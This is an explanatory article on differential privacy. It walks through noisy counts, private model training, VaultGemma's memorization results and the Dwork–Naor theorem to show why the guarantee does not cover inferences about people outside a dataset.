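# Can privacy guarantees limit what a model infers about people it never saw?

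## Background: differential privacy and the ways a model can reveal something about a person

A machine-learning model can reveal information about a person in more than one way, including by repeating the person's record. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, deliberately leaving in the identifying details. They found 3,192 pieces of protected health information from those records in the model's outputs: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

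A model can also reveal that a person's record was in its training data. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease. Anyone who can establish that a particular patient's record was used learns that the patient was infected, even if the model never repeats a line of the record.

Finally, a model can guess correctly about someone whose record was not in its training data. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the histories of 228,508 hospital patients. They then had it continue patients' histories from short openings that did not include a depression diagnosis. For patients who did have depression, the model produced the diagnosis about as often whether they were in the training data (16.4% of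 continuations) or had been kept out of it (16.8%). The guesses were weak, since the model also produced the diagnosis in 12.0% of continuations for comparable kept-out patients without depression.

The discussion below concerns correct guesses about people whose information is not in the data. The main mathematical guarantee in this area is differential privacy, which large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, describes it as quantifying the risk to individuals "when their information appears in a dataset". That condition is important because the people discussed here do not meet it.

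A dataset is a collection of records about people. A mechanism is any procedure, usually involving some randomness, that turns a dataset into a published output such as a single number, a table or a trained model. A participant is a person whose record is in the mechanism's dataset, and an outsider is a person whose record is not. These labels depend on the dataset, so a participant in one hospital's study can be an outsider to another's.

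### The definition

In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed judging a mechanism by comparing how it behaves on two datasets that are identical except for one person's record. If the two produce nearly the same outputs with nearly the same probabilities, then whatever an observer sees can owe little to that record. They called the property ε-indistinguishability, and the field now calls it differential privacy. A mechanism M satisfies it if

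Pr[M(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ Y]

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set Y of possible outputs. Pr stands for probability, and the only chance involved is the mechanism's own randomness. The definition assumes nothing about how the data came about or what the observer already believes. The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1 no output can be more than about 1.105 times as probable with one version of the record as with the other; at ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4. Because D and D′ can change places, the limit holds in both directions. At ε = 0 the output would have the same probabilities whatever the data, and would be useless.

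The guarantee must hold for every set of outputs, including unlikely ones. Dwork and colleagues describe a mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. Changing one record alters the overall distribution of outputs by only 1/n, which looks negligible for a large dataset, but each run exposes someone completely. The definition rules this mechanism out because an output that shows Anna's true entry has some probability if the dataset holds that entry and none if it holds a different one, so no finite ε can bound the ratio between the two probabilities.

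### A noisy count

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have depression. If the count is exact, someone who sees it the day before and the day after a patient is admitted can subtract to learn whether that patient has depression. The hospital can protect patients by adding random noise to the count, but it has to decide how much to add.

One person's record can change a count by at most 1. Dwork and colleagues call the largest change that one record can cause in a statistic its sensitivity, and they scale the noise to it. For a count, they use the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, a symmetric, sharply peaked curve whose height at a distance y from the centre is proportional to e^(−ε|y|). If two datasets that differ in one record have true counts c and c′, the probability densities of publishing a value t are proportional to e^(−ε|t−c|) and e^(−ε|t−c′|). The counts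 differ by at most 1, so their distances from t also differ by at most 1, and the ratio of the two densities is at most e^ε, as the definition of differential privacy requires.

With ε = 0.1, the scale of the noise is 10. Say the true count is 300 and the hospital publishes 309. If one depressed patient's entry had read "no depression", the true count would have been 299, and 309 would have been 10 away instead of 9. The published figure is therefore e^(−0.9)/e^(−1.0) ≈ 1.105 times as likely under the real data as under the altered data, which is the largest ratio ε = 0.1 allows. The noise has an average size of 10 and a standard deviation of about 14, and it stays within 30 in 95% of releases. Neither the noise nor the privacy guarantee depends on how many patients the hospital has. An error of 10 is about 3% of a count of 300 but only about 0.03% of a count of 30,000, which is why the method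 suits large datasets well.

Other statistics work the same way, with their own sensitivity in place of 1. A table that counts patients by age band has sensitivity 2, however many bands there are, because changing one patient's record can lower one band's count by 1 and raise another's by 1.

### From counts to trained models

Two properties extend the guarantee from a single count to something as large as a neural network. One is post-processing, which means that nothing anyone does to the output afterwards can weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the data. It still holds if the hospital rounds 309 to 310 and a newspaper uses the rounded figure in a forecast. This is because any result of the later processing corresponds to some set of original outputs, and the inequality already holds for every such set. The same reasoning applies to anything people do with a privately trained model,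 including asking it millions of questions.

The other is composition. When a mechanism makes several releases from the same data, the ratios multiply, so the ε values add up. Ten separate noisy counts at ε = 0.1 amount to one release at ε = 1. Repeated releases weaken the guarantee because an observer can combine them. If all ten report the same quantity, for example, averaging them cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 14 to about 4.5. Dwork and colleagues proved that the ε values add up in this way even when the observer chooses each question based on earlier answers, and they describe ε as a "privacy budget" that the questions use up.

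Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, in many small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes for each one a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the parameters so that the model does better on that example. A gradient has no natural upper limit, so a single odd record could pull the model a long way. The usual private method, which *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) traces to work by Abadi and others in 2016, imposes a limit and then adds noise to match. In the notation of *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), slightly simplified, each gradient g becomes

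g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is the limit. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds bell-curve (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divides by the batch size and updates the parameters with the result. C plays the part that 1 played in the count: it is the most that one example can contribute, and σ sets how thoroughly the noise hides a contribution of that size. Each step is then a private release, composition adds up the cost of all the steps, and the finished model is private by post-processing, as *Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing* (2022) points out. Gaussian noise does require a slightly looser definition, which adds a tiny constant δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality.

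Google's VaultGemma Team (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a language model with a billion parameters in this way from the first step, with ε at most 2 and δ about one in ten billion. To test for memorization, the team took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. The team detected no copying, exact or approximate, whereas every earlier Gemma model without the guarantee had shown some. The private model performed worse, however, scoring 11 on a trivia benchmark against 40 for a non-private model of the same size. The team placed it roughly level with non-private models from five years before.

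A value of ε means little without knowing what the developers chose to count as one record. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team made these sequences by combining short documents and splitting long ones. Some documents may have entered the data as many as seven times, with each repeated sequence counted as a separate unit. A person whose details fill several sequences gets less protection than ε = 2 suggests, because the bound loosens with each additional sequence about them. Removing duplicates would only partly help, because ordinary deduplication leaves near-copies in place. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-copy of a passage can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy does. A stricter guarantee uses the user as its unit, so that D and D′ differ in everything one user contributed,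 however much that is. A hospital would similarly choose between protecting one admission and protecting one patient.

### Prior and posterior odds

To say how much an output reveals, one needs a measure of how far it moves an observer's beliefs. Odds are the convenient one. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 12% chance corresponds to odds of 12/88, or about 0.14. Prior odds are the observer's odds before seeing the output and posterior odds are those afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

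posterior odds = prior odds × Pr(output if the claim is true) / Pr(output if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. An output that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing.

About 12% of the patients whom Stibbe and colleagues kept out of training had a depression diagnosis, so an observer who knows nothing else about such a patient starts at odds of 0.14. The observer runs the model once on the opening of the patient's history, and the continuation contains depression. That happens 16.8% of the time for patients who have the condition and 12.0% for those who do not, if the comparison group is typical. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, so the posterior odds are about 0.19 and the probability rises from 12% to 16%.

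Differential privacy also caps a likelihood ratio. Suppose an observer knows every record in a dataset but one and is unsure whether the remaining participant's record lists depression. The mechanism's output can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε. Ignoring δ, an observer who starts at 12% can reach about 13% at ε = 0.1 and about 50% at ε = 2. The cap applies to what a participant's own record adds, so it does not cover outsiders, who have no record in the dataset.

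### Membership inference and attribute inference

Researchers who attack models to test their privacy mostly pursue one of two goals. In membership inference, the attacker has all or much of a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) sets this up as an experiment. A referee trains a model on records drawn from a population, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of those records or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker can query the model and guesses which kind of record it received. The attacker's advantage is the share of training records it calls members minus the share of fresh records it calls members.

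Yeom and colleagues proved that under differential privacy this advantage is at most e^ε − 1. At ε = 0.1 the bound is about 0.105, so an attacker who wrongly flags half of the fresh records can correctly flag at most about 60% of the training records. Above ε ≈ 0.69 the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. What a successful attack reveals depends on the dataset. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, note that such an attack can disclose where a patient received care, although the one they ran on a hospital-record model could not reliably tell members from non-members.

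In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and wants the rest, for instance a patient's genotype given the other entries in the medical file. Salem and colleagues confine the term to records in the training data. Yeom and colleagues want to isolate the risk that comes from having been in the data, so they define the attacker's advantage as how much better the attack does on training records than on records from the general population. That subtraction suits their purpose, but it also removes everything the model lets an attacker infer about people in general. By this measure, the attack on depression diagnoses had an advantage of about minus half a percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the model's continuations carried some information about both groups. To cover people outside the training data, attribute inference must be defined more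 widely, as predicting an undisclosed trait of anybody, participant or not.

A correct prediction about a participant can come from statistical inference or from memorization. Tonekaboni and colleagues illustrate the difference with tuberculosis. A good medical model should suggest the disease for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. It should not suggest it for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient had tuberculosis in the training data. The first prediction is statistical inference because it applies a pattern from other people's records to this person's known features, while the second relies on a memorized record of the patient.

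Stibbe and colleagues measured memorization separately from the correlations a model learns. They attached a random label, A or B, to each patient's history, trained a second model on the result and tested whether it could recover the labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.549 for patients in the training data, which indicates slight memorization. It scored 0.500 for other patients, because their labels were random and could not be inferred from anyone else's. Depression, unlike a random label, is correlated with other entries in a medical history, and a model can learn those correlations from anyone's records.

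## Why the guarantee does not cover outsiders

Differential privacy compares two hypothetical worlds, which Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) call A and B in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*. In world A, an analysis uses a person's record, while in world B the same analysis uses only everyone else's records. If the analysis is differentially private, every possible result is almost as likely in one world as in the other, so a person who has nothing to fear in world B has little to fear in world A. Kifer and colleagues point out that a person might strongly prefer that nobody had carried out the analysis at all. Differential privacy does not address that preference, because the analysis takes place in both worlds.

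An outsider has no record to remove, so the two worlds that the guarantee compares contain the same dataset. Every output is equally likely in both, and the guarantee holds trivially, even at ε = 0. It would hold for outsiders even if a hospital published all its patients' files in full. Since every mechanism satisfies the guarantee for outsiders, the guarantee cannot limit what anyone concludes about them. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius wanted a much stronger protection. He counted a release as a disclosure whenever it let someone determine a person's record more accurately than they could without it (Bailie, Gong and Meng, *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*, 2024).

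### A study of smokers

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Researchers study 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers, and the group sizes are public. A certain lung disease affects 1,500 of the smokers and 100 of the non-smokers. The researchers add Laplace noise of scale 10 to each of these two counts and publish the results. Each participant belongs to only one group, so one person's diagnosis can change only one count, by at most 1. The two noisy counts together therefore satisfy differential privacy at ε = 0.1, not 0.2.

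Maria smokes and took no part in the study. An insurer knows that she smokes and that about 8% of people have the disease, but does not know that smoking is linked to it. The insurer's odds that Maria is ill are therefore 8/92, or 0.087. Then the counts of 1,509 and 94 are published. If Maria is like the smokers in the study, the probability that she is ill is about 15%, which doubles the odds to about 0.18. For a non-smoker who stayed out of the study, the probability drops from 8% to about 1%, and the odds fall by a factor of more than eight.

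If Maria had joined, her record would have raised the smokers' count by 1 or left it unchanged, and it would have changed the probability of any particular pair of published counts by a factor of at most 1.105. The doubling comes from the other smokers' records, so her staying out could not prevent it.

The noise barely obscures the pattern. It rarely exceeds 30, so the published rate for smokers is usually between 14.7% and 15.3%. Sampling error matters more, since the rate in a random sample of 10,000 smokers typically differs from the true rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

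A stricter ε does not reliably protect Maria. At ε = 0.01 the noise is ten times larger, but the published rate for smokers still mostly falls between 12% and 18%, well above the rate for non-smokers. At ε = 0.001 the noise can reach 3,000 in either direction, which hides the difference between the groups. But if the researchers recruit a million smokers, of whom 150,000 are ill, noise of that size leaves the published rate between 14.7% and 15.3%. By enlarging the study, they can give participants a very strict guarantee and still learn just as much about Maria.

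Outsiders do gain some protection when a pattern rests on few records. Suppose 40 of the smokers carry a rare gene variant and 20 of those are ill. If the researchers also publish that count, with noise of scale 10, an observer sees 20 plus or minus 30 and learns almost nothing about carriers outside the study. This protection comes from the small sample, so a study with 4,000 carriers would reveal the pattern under the same guarantee.

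Kifer and colleagues give a real case with the same structure. People's Facebook Likes correlate with their sexual orientation, politics and religion. An analyst could learn those correlations from one set of users under differential privacy, then apply them to anyone whose Likes are public. People disagree about whether such an inference violates privacy, but differential privacy does not prevent it.

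### Cause and association

The insurer's new belief about Maria rests on an association between her health and the published counts, although her health did not affect those counts. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, argue that differential privacy should be understood as a limit on how much one data point can cause the output to change, not as a limit on associations.

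Tschantz and colleagues diagram the example of a mother, Ada, and her son, Byron, who are thinking of joining a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from Ada's genetic status to Byron's, because he inherits her genes. Another runs from each person's status to their data point, the entry they supply to the survey. Arrows from these data points, and from those of the other participants, lead through the private algorithm to the published output.

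Ada's disease status can affect the output through both her own data point and Byron's. Between surveys in which Ada has the disease and surveys in which she does not, both entries tend to differ, so the output's probabilities can differ by more than a factor of e^ε. The output can therefore reveal more about Ada than a quick reading of the definition suggests.

An intervention works differently. If a scientist tossed a coin and gave Byron the disease on heads, his data point could change, and the output's probabilities would shift by a factor of at most e^ε. Ada's status would stay the same, because a son's genes do not affect his mother's. Byron's status would also no longer be evidence about hers, because the coin would have determined it. If the scientist instead changed Ada's status before Byron inherited it, both data points could change, and the limit would be e^(2ε), or about 1.22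 at ε = 0.1. If someone altered only Ada's entry in the survey, Byron's entry would stay the same, and the limit would again be e^ε, however closely the two are related.

Written as a formula, the causal version of the definition is

Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] ≤ e^ε × Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)]

where O is the output, Dᵢ is person i's data point, and "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the value by intervention. Tschantz and colleagues prove that this condition, if it holds for every possible population, is equivalent to ordinary differential privacy with the same ε.

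Differential privacy gives the inequality for each possible set of other people's records. The inequality still holds after averaging over those sets, weighted by how often the population produces them, because changing one entry by hand leaves the other entries as they were, so the weights are the same on both sides. The converse uses a population in which everyone else's records are certain to have particular values. The average then has only one term, and the inequality becomes the original definition for that dataset. This works for any values, so it recovers the whole definition.

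The first half fails if we replace the intervention with an observation, Dᵢ = d. Seeing that Ada's entry is positive makes it more likely that Byron's is too, so the weights differ between the two sides. The observational version follows from differential privacy only if the records are independent of one another or the observer already knows all but one of them.

Differential privacy hides the data that comes from each individual, but not data about them that comes from other people. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal claim in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a blog post about their own research, that differential privacy assumes independent records. Frank McSherry, who co-wrote the 2006 definition, objected in the comments that the guarantee holds whether or not the records are correlated. He wrote that correlation breaks only a stronger guarantee, which differential privacy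 never offered.

Tschantz and colleagues connect the distinction between "secrets from you" and "secrets about you" to their diagram. Ada's data point is a secret from her, which she can withhold or falsify. Her genetic status is a secret about her, which she cannot change and which other people's entries may reveal. Differential privacy protects the data point. Maria did not contribute a data point to the smoking study, so the study holds no secrets from her, although its results bear on a secret about her.

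Maria's health and the study's published counts have a common cause, the effect of smoking on the lungs. Smoking made some participants ill, and their illnesses were recorded in the data points that determined the counts. It may have made Maria ill as well. Differential privacy weakens the effect of each participant's data point on the output, but thousands of data points shift the smokers' count in the same direction, and their combined effect remains.

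Tschantz and colleagues show that differential privacy bounds a relative risk, a measure commonly used in medical research. Relative risk is the probability of an event under one condition divided by its probability under another. Smokers have a relative risk of 15 for the disease, because 15% of them have it, compared with 1% of non-smokers. With ε = 0.1, changing one participant's entry gives any published result a relative risk of at most 1.105. The researchers can therefore report that smoking has a large effect on disease while limiting each record to a small effect on their report.

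### Comparing two posteriors

Tschantz and colleagues credit Kasiviswanathan and Smith with a version of this point in terms of beliefs. The insurer's odds about Maria moved a long way from prior to posterior, and differential privacy did not limit that change. Kasiviswanathan and Smith instead compare two posteriors, the observer's belief after seeing an output from the dataset that includes a person's record and the belief the observer would reach if the same output came from a dataset without that record. Differential privacy keeps these posteriors close, whatever the observer believed beforehand and however the records are correlated.

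Omar is a smoker who did join the study. The insurer starts with the same 8% for him as for Maria. If his record had been missing and the counts had still come out at 1,509 and 94, the insurer would have arrived at about 15%. Including his record can change the odds by a factor of at most 1.105, so the probability is between about 14% and 16%.

By Bayes' rule, both posterior odds start from the same prior odds, so the prior cancels and their ratio depends only on how much Omar's record changes the probability of the output. In general that ratio can reach e^(2ε), since his record might make the output more likely if he is ill and less likely if he is healthy. In a count of sick people, a healthy participant adds nothing, just as if he were absent. Omar's record can therefore change the probability only if he is ill, and the limit is e^ε.

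Joining the study therefore raises the posterior for Omar by about a percentage point. The rise from 8% to about 15% applies to both him and Maria. Maria's two posteriors are identical because the dataset never contained her record. The guarantee ensures that taking part leaves Omar about as exposed as Maria, but it doesn't limit her exposure.

### Why private learning works on outsiders

The insurer's reasoning about Maria is sound only if the pattern in the study also holds outside it, which is not true of every pattern. A model can overfit, meaning it picks up quirks of its training records that are absent from the wider population, and so does better on participants than on outsiders. Differential privacy helps prevent this. Cynthia Dwork and others proved in 2015 that what a differentially private procedure finds in a random sample also holds, approximately, in the population the sample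 came from.

Suppose a developer trains a model with ε = 0.1 on a random sample of people, and the model wrongly predicts the disease status of 20% of them. Now suppose the developer had replaced one participant, Omar, with a random stranger before training. The two datasets differ in one record, so the probability of an error about Omar can change by a factor of at most 1.105, which puts it between 18.1% and 22.1%. Omar is now an outsider, and he and the stranger are both random members of the same population, so this probability is also the model's average error rate on outsiders.

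These figures are averages over possible samples and over the noise in training. The 2015 theorem is stronger because it shows that a big gap is improbable in a large enough sample. It also covers an analyst who chooses each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. This often produces false findings, since the analyst can end up pursuing patterns that appear in one sample only by chance.

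The argument weakens as ε grows. At ε = 2, it would allow a 10% error rate on participants to rise to 74% on outsiders. It also limits only the gap in accuracy between the two groups, not the level of accuracy. A model that ignores its training data has no gap but is useless. The argument applies only to outsiders from the population the developer sampled, so a study of smokers in one country may mislead an insurer in another.

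Within those limits, a private model that predicts well for the people in its training data also predicts about equally well for similar people outside it, because it must rely on patterns that do not depend on any one participant. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that this is why researchers have found uses for differential privacy unrelated to privacy. Those researchers want to limit the effect of each data point.

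### What Google promises for VaultGemma

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to single training sequences. In the announcement of *VaultGemma*, Google's researchers explain that if a fact, or the information needed to infer it, occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", and its answers will resemble those of a model that never trained on that sequence. But if many sequences contain relevant information, they add, VaultGemma will in general be able to provide it. In the model card, Google likewise calls the model private "with respect to the individual examples in the training set".

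The phrase "essentially does not know" suits facts that are hard to guess, such as telephone numbers, better than traits with only a few possible values. Suppose a model that never saw the sequence would produce someone's telephone number once in a million attempts. At ε = 2, VaultGemma could produce it about seven times in a million. But if that model would name a person's illness correctly 10% of the time, the guarantee allows VaultGemma to do so 74% of the time.

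Repetition quickly weakens the bound. Kifer and colleagues note that the guarantee for a set of k records weakens to kε. A telephone number that appears in five sequences has an effective ε of 10, and the once-in-a-million answer could come up 2% of the time. At seven sequences the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits how often that answer can appear.

The settings in the technical report on *VaultGemma* show why the noise does not hide widely shared patterns. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences, and the noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the largest contribution a single sequence could make. This noise, together with the random choice of sequences for each step, is enough to obscure one sequence. But if 1,000 sequences push the parameters in the same direction, their combined push can be more than 1,600 times the noise's standard deviation.

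Google found no memorization in VaultGemma when it tested a broad sample. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested repeated text instead. They gave VaultGemma the first half of each of 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model with twice as many parameters. The test assumes that VaultGemma's training data overlaps with the Pile, which Google has not confirmed.

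In one case, VaultGemma correctly supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of effectively random characters. No general pattern could have predicted those characters, so the model appears to have memorized a repeated string rather than inferred it statistically. This does not contradict the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time.

Private training also preserves facts that are common in the data but not repeated word for word, though with losses. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had several models write encyclopedia articles from a title and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On AI topics, 43% of claims from the privately trained VaultGemma were correct, compared with 52% for a non-private Gemma model of the same size and 28% for GPT-2 XL, an older model whose training data predates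 most of those topics. On recent science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, at about 39%, while the non-private Gemma reached 50%.

In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and varied how often each appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 occurrences per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of them even at that frequency. These thresholds come from a very small dataset and do not apply to VaultGemma, which was trained on a much larger one and learned many facts at ε = 2. But the experiment shows that private training can keep a model from learning a pattern at all when too few records support it, as with the 40 carriers of a rare gene variant.

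VaultGemma seems to have had no successor in 2026. None appears among the year's posts up to October on Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page, and in November *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model. Google's follow-up work has concentrated on private fine-tuning, which applies differential privacy only while an existing model is trained further on new data. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters this way. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) described the aim as protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction.

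When only the fine-tuning is private, people whose information is only in the original training data are outsiders to the guarantee. The *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the model may have memorized personal details beforehand and private fine-tuning does not erase them. These people are at greater risk than Maria, because an observer could only make a statistical guess about her.

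## Why no useful release can prevent all inference

Dalenius's goal is stricter than differential privacy and would protect Maria, but two theorems show that no useful release can meet it. As computer scientists usually state it, the goal is that access to a database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. The smoking study fails this test because the insurer used the study's counts to double its estimate of the odds that Maria is ill.

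Dalenius's original definition of disclosure covered people a survey could not reach. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) reprints it almost word for word. Dalenius begins with a total population, such as all Swedish citizens, and a survey that can reach only some of them, such as those living in Sweden. A disclosure can concern anyone in the total population, including a citizen living abroad. He also allows for what the person looking at the statistics knows from other sources, which researchers now call auxiliary information.

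He called eliminating disclosure in this sense "not operationally feasible" (quoted by Tschantz and colleagues). The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology likewise warned that requiring zero risk would end a large proportion of US agencies' releases at the time. These were practical judgments, and a proof came almost thirty years later.

### Why encryption can meet such a standard

Cryptographers do achieve a similar goal. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined semantic security, which requires that seeing an encrypted message does not help an eavesdropper work out anything about its contents. Encryption schemes meet this standard, given reasonable assumptions about which computations are too hard to carry out.

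Dwork's 2006 paper *Differential Privacy* explains why a database cannot give the same guarantee as encryption. An encrypted message can be useful to its recipient, who has the key, and useless to an eavesdropper, who doesn't. A published statistic has no key, so an insurer who looks up the smoking study sees the same counts as a doctor, and anything that makes them informative for the doctor makes them informative for the insurer.

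The proof also relies on the fact that someone who knows a database knows roughly what every reader will learn from it, and can use that knowledge as a password shared with the readers. Encryption differs because someone who knows a message but not the key cannot predict the encrypted version, and so cannot prepare a hint that it would unlock.

### Dwork and Naor's theorem

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, introduce their proof with an example. Suppose people's exact heights are secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This remark reveals little by itself, but if the attacker looks up the average and finds it is 66 inches, they learn that Terry Gross is 64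 inches tall, whether or not she is in the database.

The theorem restates the parable as a contest between an attacker and a simulator. Someone who knows the database writes a hint, which serves as the auxiliary information. The attacker receives the hint and the mechanism's output, while the simulator receives only the hint. Both know the probability distribution the database came from, and both try to name a secret that is hard to guess from that distribution alone. The simulator represents Dalenius's person without access, so if the attacker succeeds far more often, the difference comes from access to the output. Dwork and Naor also assume that the output without the hint would not reveal the secret, so a careless mechanism cannot explain the attacker's success. They prove that for any useful mechanism there is a hint that makes the gap between the two success rates close to 1.

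Dwork and Naor define "useful" with a list of yes-or-no questions about the data, whose answers a reader can learn from the output but could not have predicted. The answers, written as 1s and 0s, form the utility vector, w. Its unpredictability is measured by its min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of its most likely value. If there are eight independent answers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, every possible list has probability 1/256 and the min-entropy is 8 bits. More predictable answers contribute less, but their contributions add up. A reader who could guess each of 20 independent answers correctly 90% of the time would get the whole list right only 12% of the time, so the min-entropy is about 3 bits.

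The hint's author uses these answers as a one-time pad, a string of random bits that hides a message from everyone who lacks the string. XOR, written ⊕, combines the pad and the message, giving 0 where their bits match and 1 where they differ. Applying the same pad again restores the message. Real answers are not perfectly random, so the author first puts w through a strong extractor. This function takes an unevenly random string and a random seed, and returns a shorter string that looks almost perfectly random even to someone who knows the seed.

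Suppose the secret is Maria's blood type, which is B. Two bits encode the type, with O as 00, A as 01, B as 10 and AB as 11. Maria took no part in a study whose answers to eight unpredictable questions are 10110010. A friend who has seen both the study and Maria's medical file chooses a seed that combines answers 1, 4 and 7 into the first bit of the pad and answers 2, 3 and 8 into the second. The first bit is 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 1 and the second is 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 1.

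| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Maria's blood type, B | 10 |
| Pad made from the study's answers | 11 |
| Hint, 10 ⊕ 11 | 01 |
| Result for a reader of the study, 01 ⊕ 11 | 10 |

The friend posts the seed and the bits 01. Anyone who has read the study can rebuild the pad and recover 10. For anyone who has not, the pad is equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11, which would make Maria's blood type A, O, AB or B. The hint alone doesn't change that person's odds, so by Dalenius's test the study discloses Maria's blood type. If the friend had posted the blood type outright, the study would have played no part.

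Longer secrets need more useful answers. For a secret of ℓ bits, the theorem requires w to have a min-entropy of at least

3ℓ + 2 log₂(1/η)

where η measures how far the pad may fall short of perfect randomness. Part of this is a reserve, because a secret that comes from the database may be correlated with the useful answers, and the pad must still look random to someone who knows the secret. The gap between the two players' chances of success is then at least

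1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^(−ℓ))

where γ is the chance that the database contains no suitable secret and μ is the chance of naming one without a hint. With a 20-bit secret, η = 0.001 and γ and μ both at 0.01, the attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time and the simulator about 1% of the time. The useful answers need 80 bits of min-entropy between them. An ordinary table can supply that. Even for a reader who knows that 15% of smokers have the disease, the exact number of cases in a random sample of 10,000 has a min-entropy of about 6.5 bits, so 13 independent counts of this kind would do.

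### Why noise does not help

Dwork and Naor use a fuzzy extractor to make the hint work when answers are noisy. Whoever writes the hint cannot know which noisy answers a particular reader will see, and a single different answer can flip a bit of the pad. The extractor supplies a public correction string, so anyone whose answers are close enough recovers exactly the same pad.

Error-correcting codes make this possible, and the simplest one repeats a bit. Suppose the author wants to share the random bit 1. The author repeats it five times to get 11111, then XORs that string with five answers from a trial run of the mechanism, say 10110. The result, 01001, is the correction string. A reader's own run might give 10010, which differs from the trial run in one answer. XORing that with the correction string gives 11011, and the majority of those bits are 1. The method tolerates two differences in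 five answers, and better codes need fewer answers per shared bit.

Publishing a correction string unavoidably wastes some of the answers' unpredictability. Anyone who sees the string 01001, for example, knows that the trial answers were either 01001 or 10110, so five unpredictable answers produce only one secret bit. A noisy release therefore has to contain more useful answers than an exact one to carry the same secret. The correction string could also give a secret away if it were computed from the true answers. It is instead computed from a trial run of the mechanism, whose output the theorem already assumes is safe to publish.

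Noise prevents this attack only if two runs of the mechanism no longer give similar answers, in which case ordinary readers cannot rely on the answers either. A differentially private release that remains accurate is therefore as exposed to the attack as any other release. The attack also takes little computation, so a release cannot be protected as encrypted data is, by making the attack take too long.

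In Dwork and Naor's formal statement, the secret is something one could learn from the database, but Dwork points out that a variant threatens people who are not in it, as with Maria's blood type. Outsiders are, if anything, easier targets, because when the secret is independent of the data, the author needs no reserve, and a 20-bit secret requires 40 bits of min-entropy instead of 80. Dwork says she replaced an absolute promise about disclosure with differential privacy's relative one because outsiders are exposed.

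### The no-free-lunch theorem

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues emphasise in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) that Dwork and Naor's attack works even if there is only one possible distribution and everybody knows it. The attack does need a hint. In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved a different impossibility result, the no-free-lunch theorem, which needs no hint and applies to any guarantee meant to hold however the data came about.

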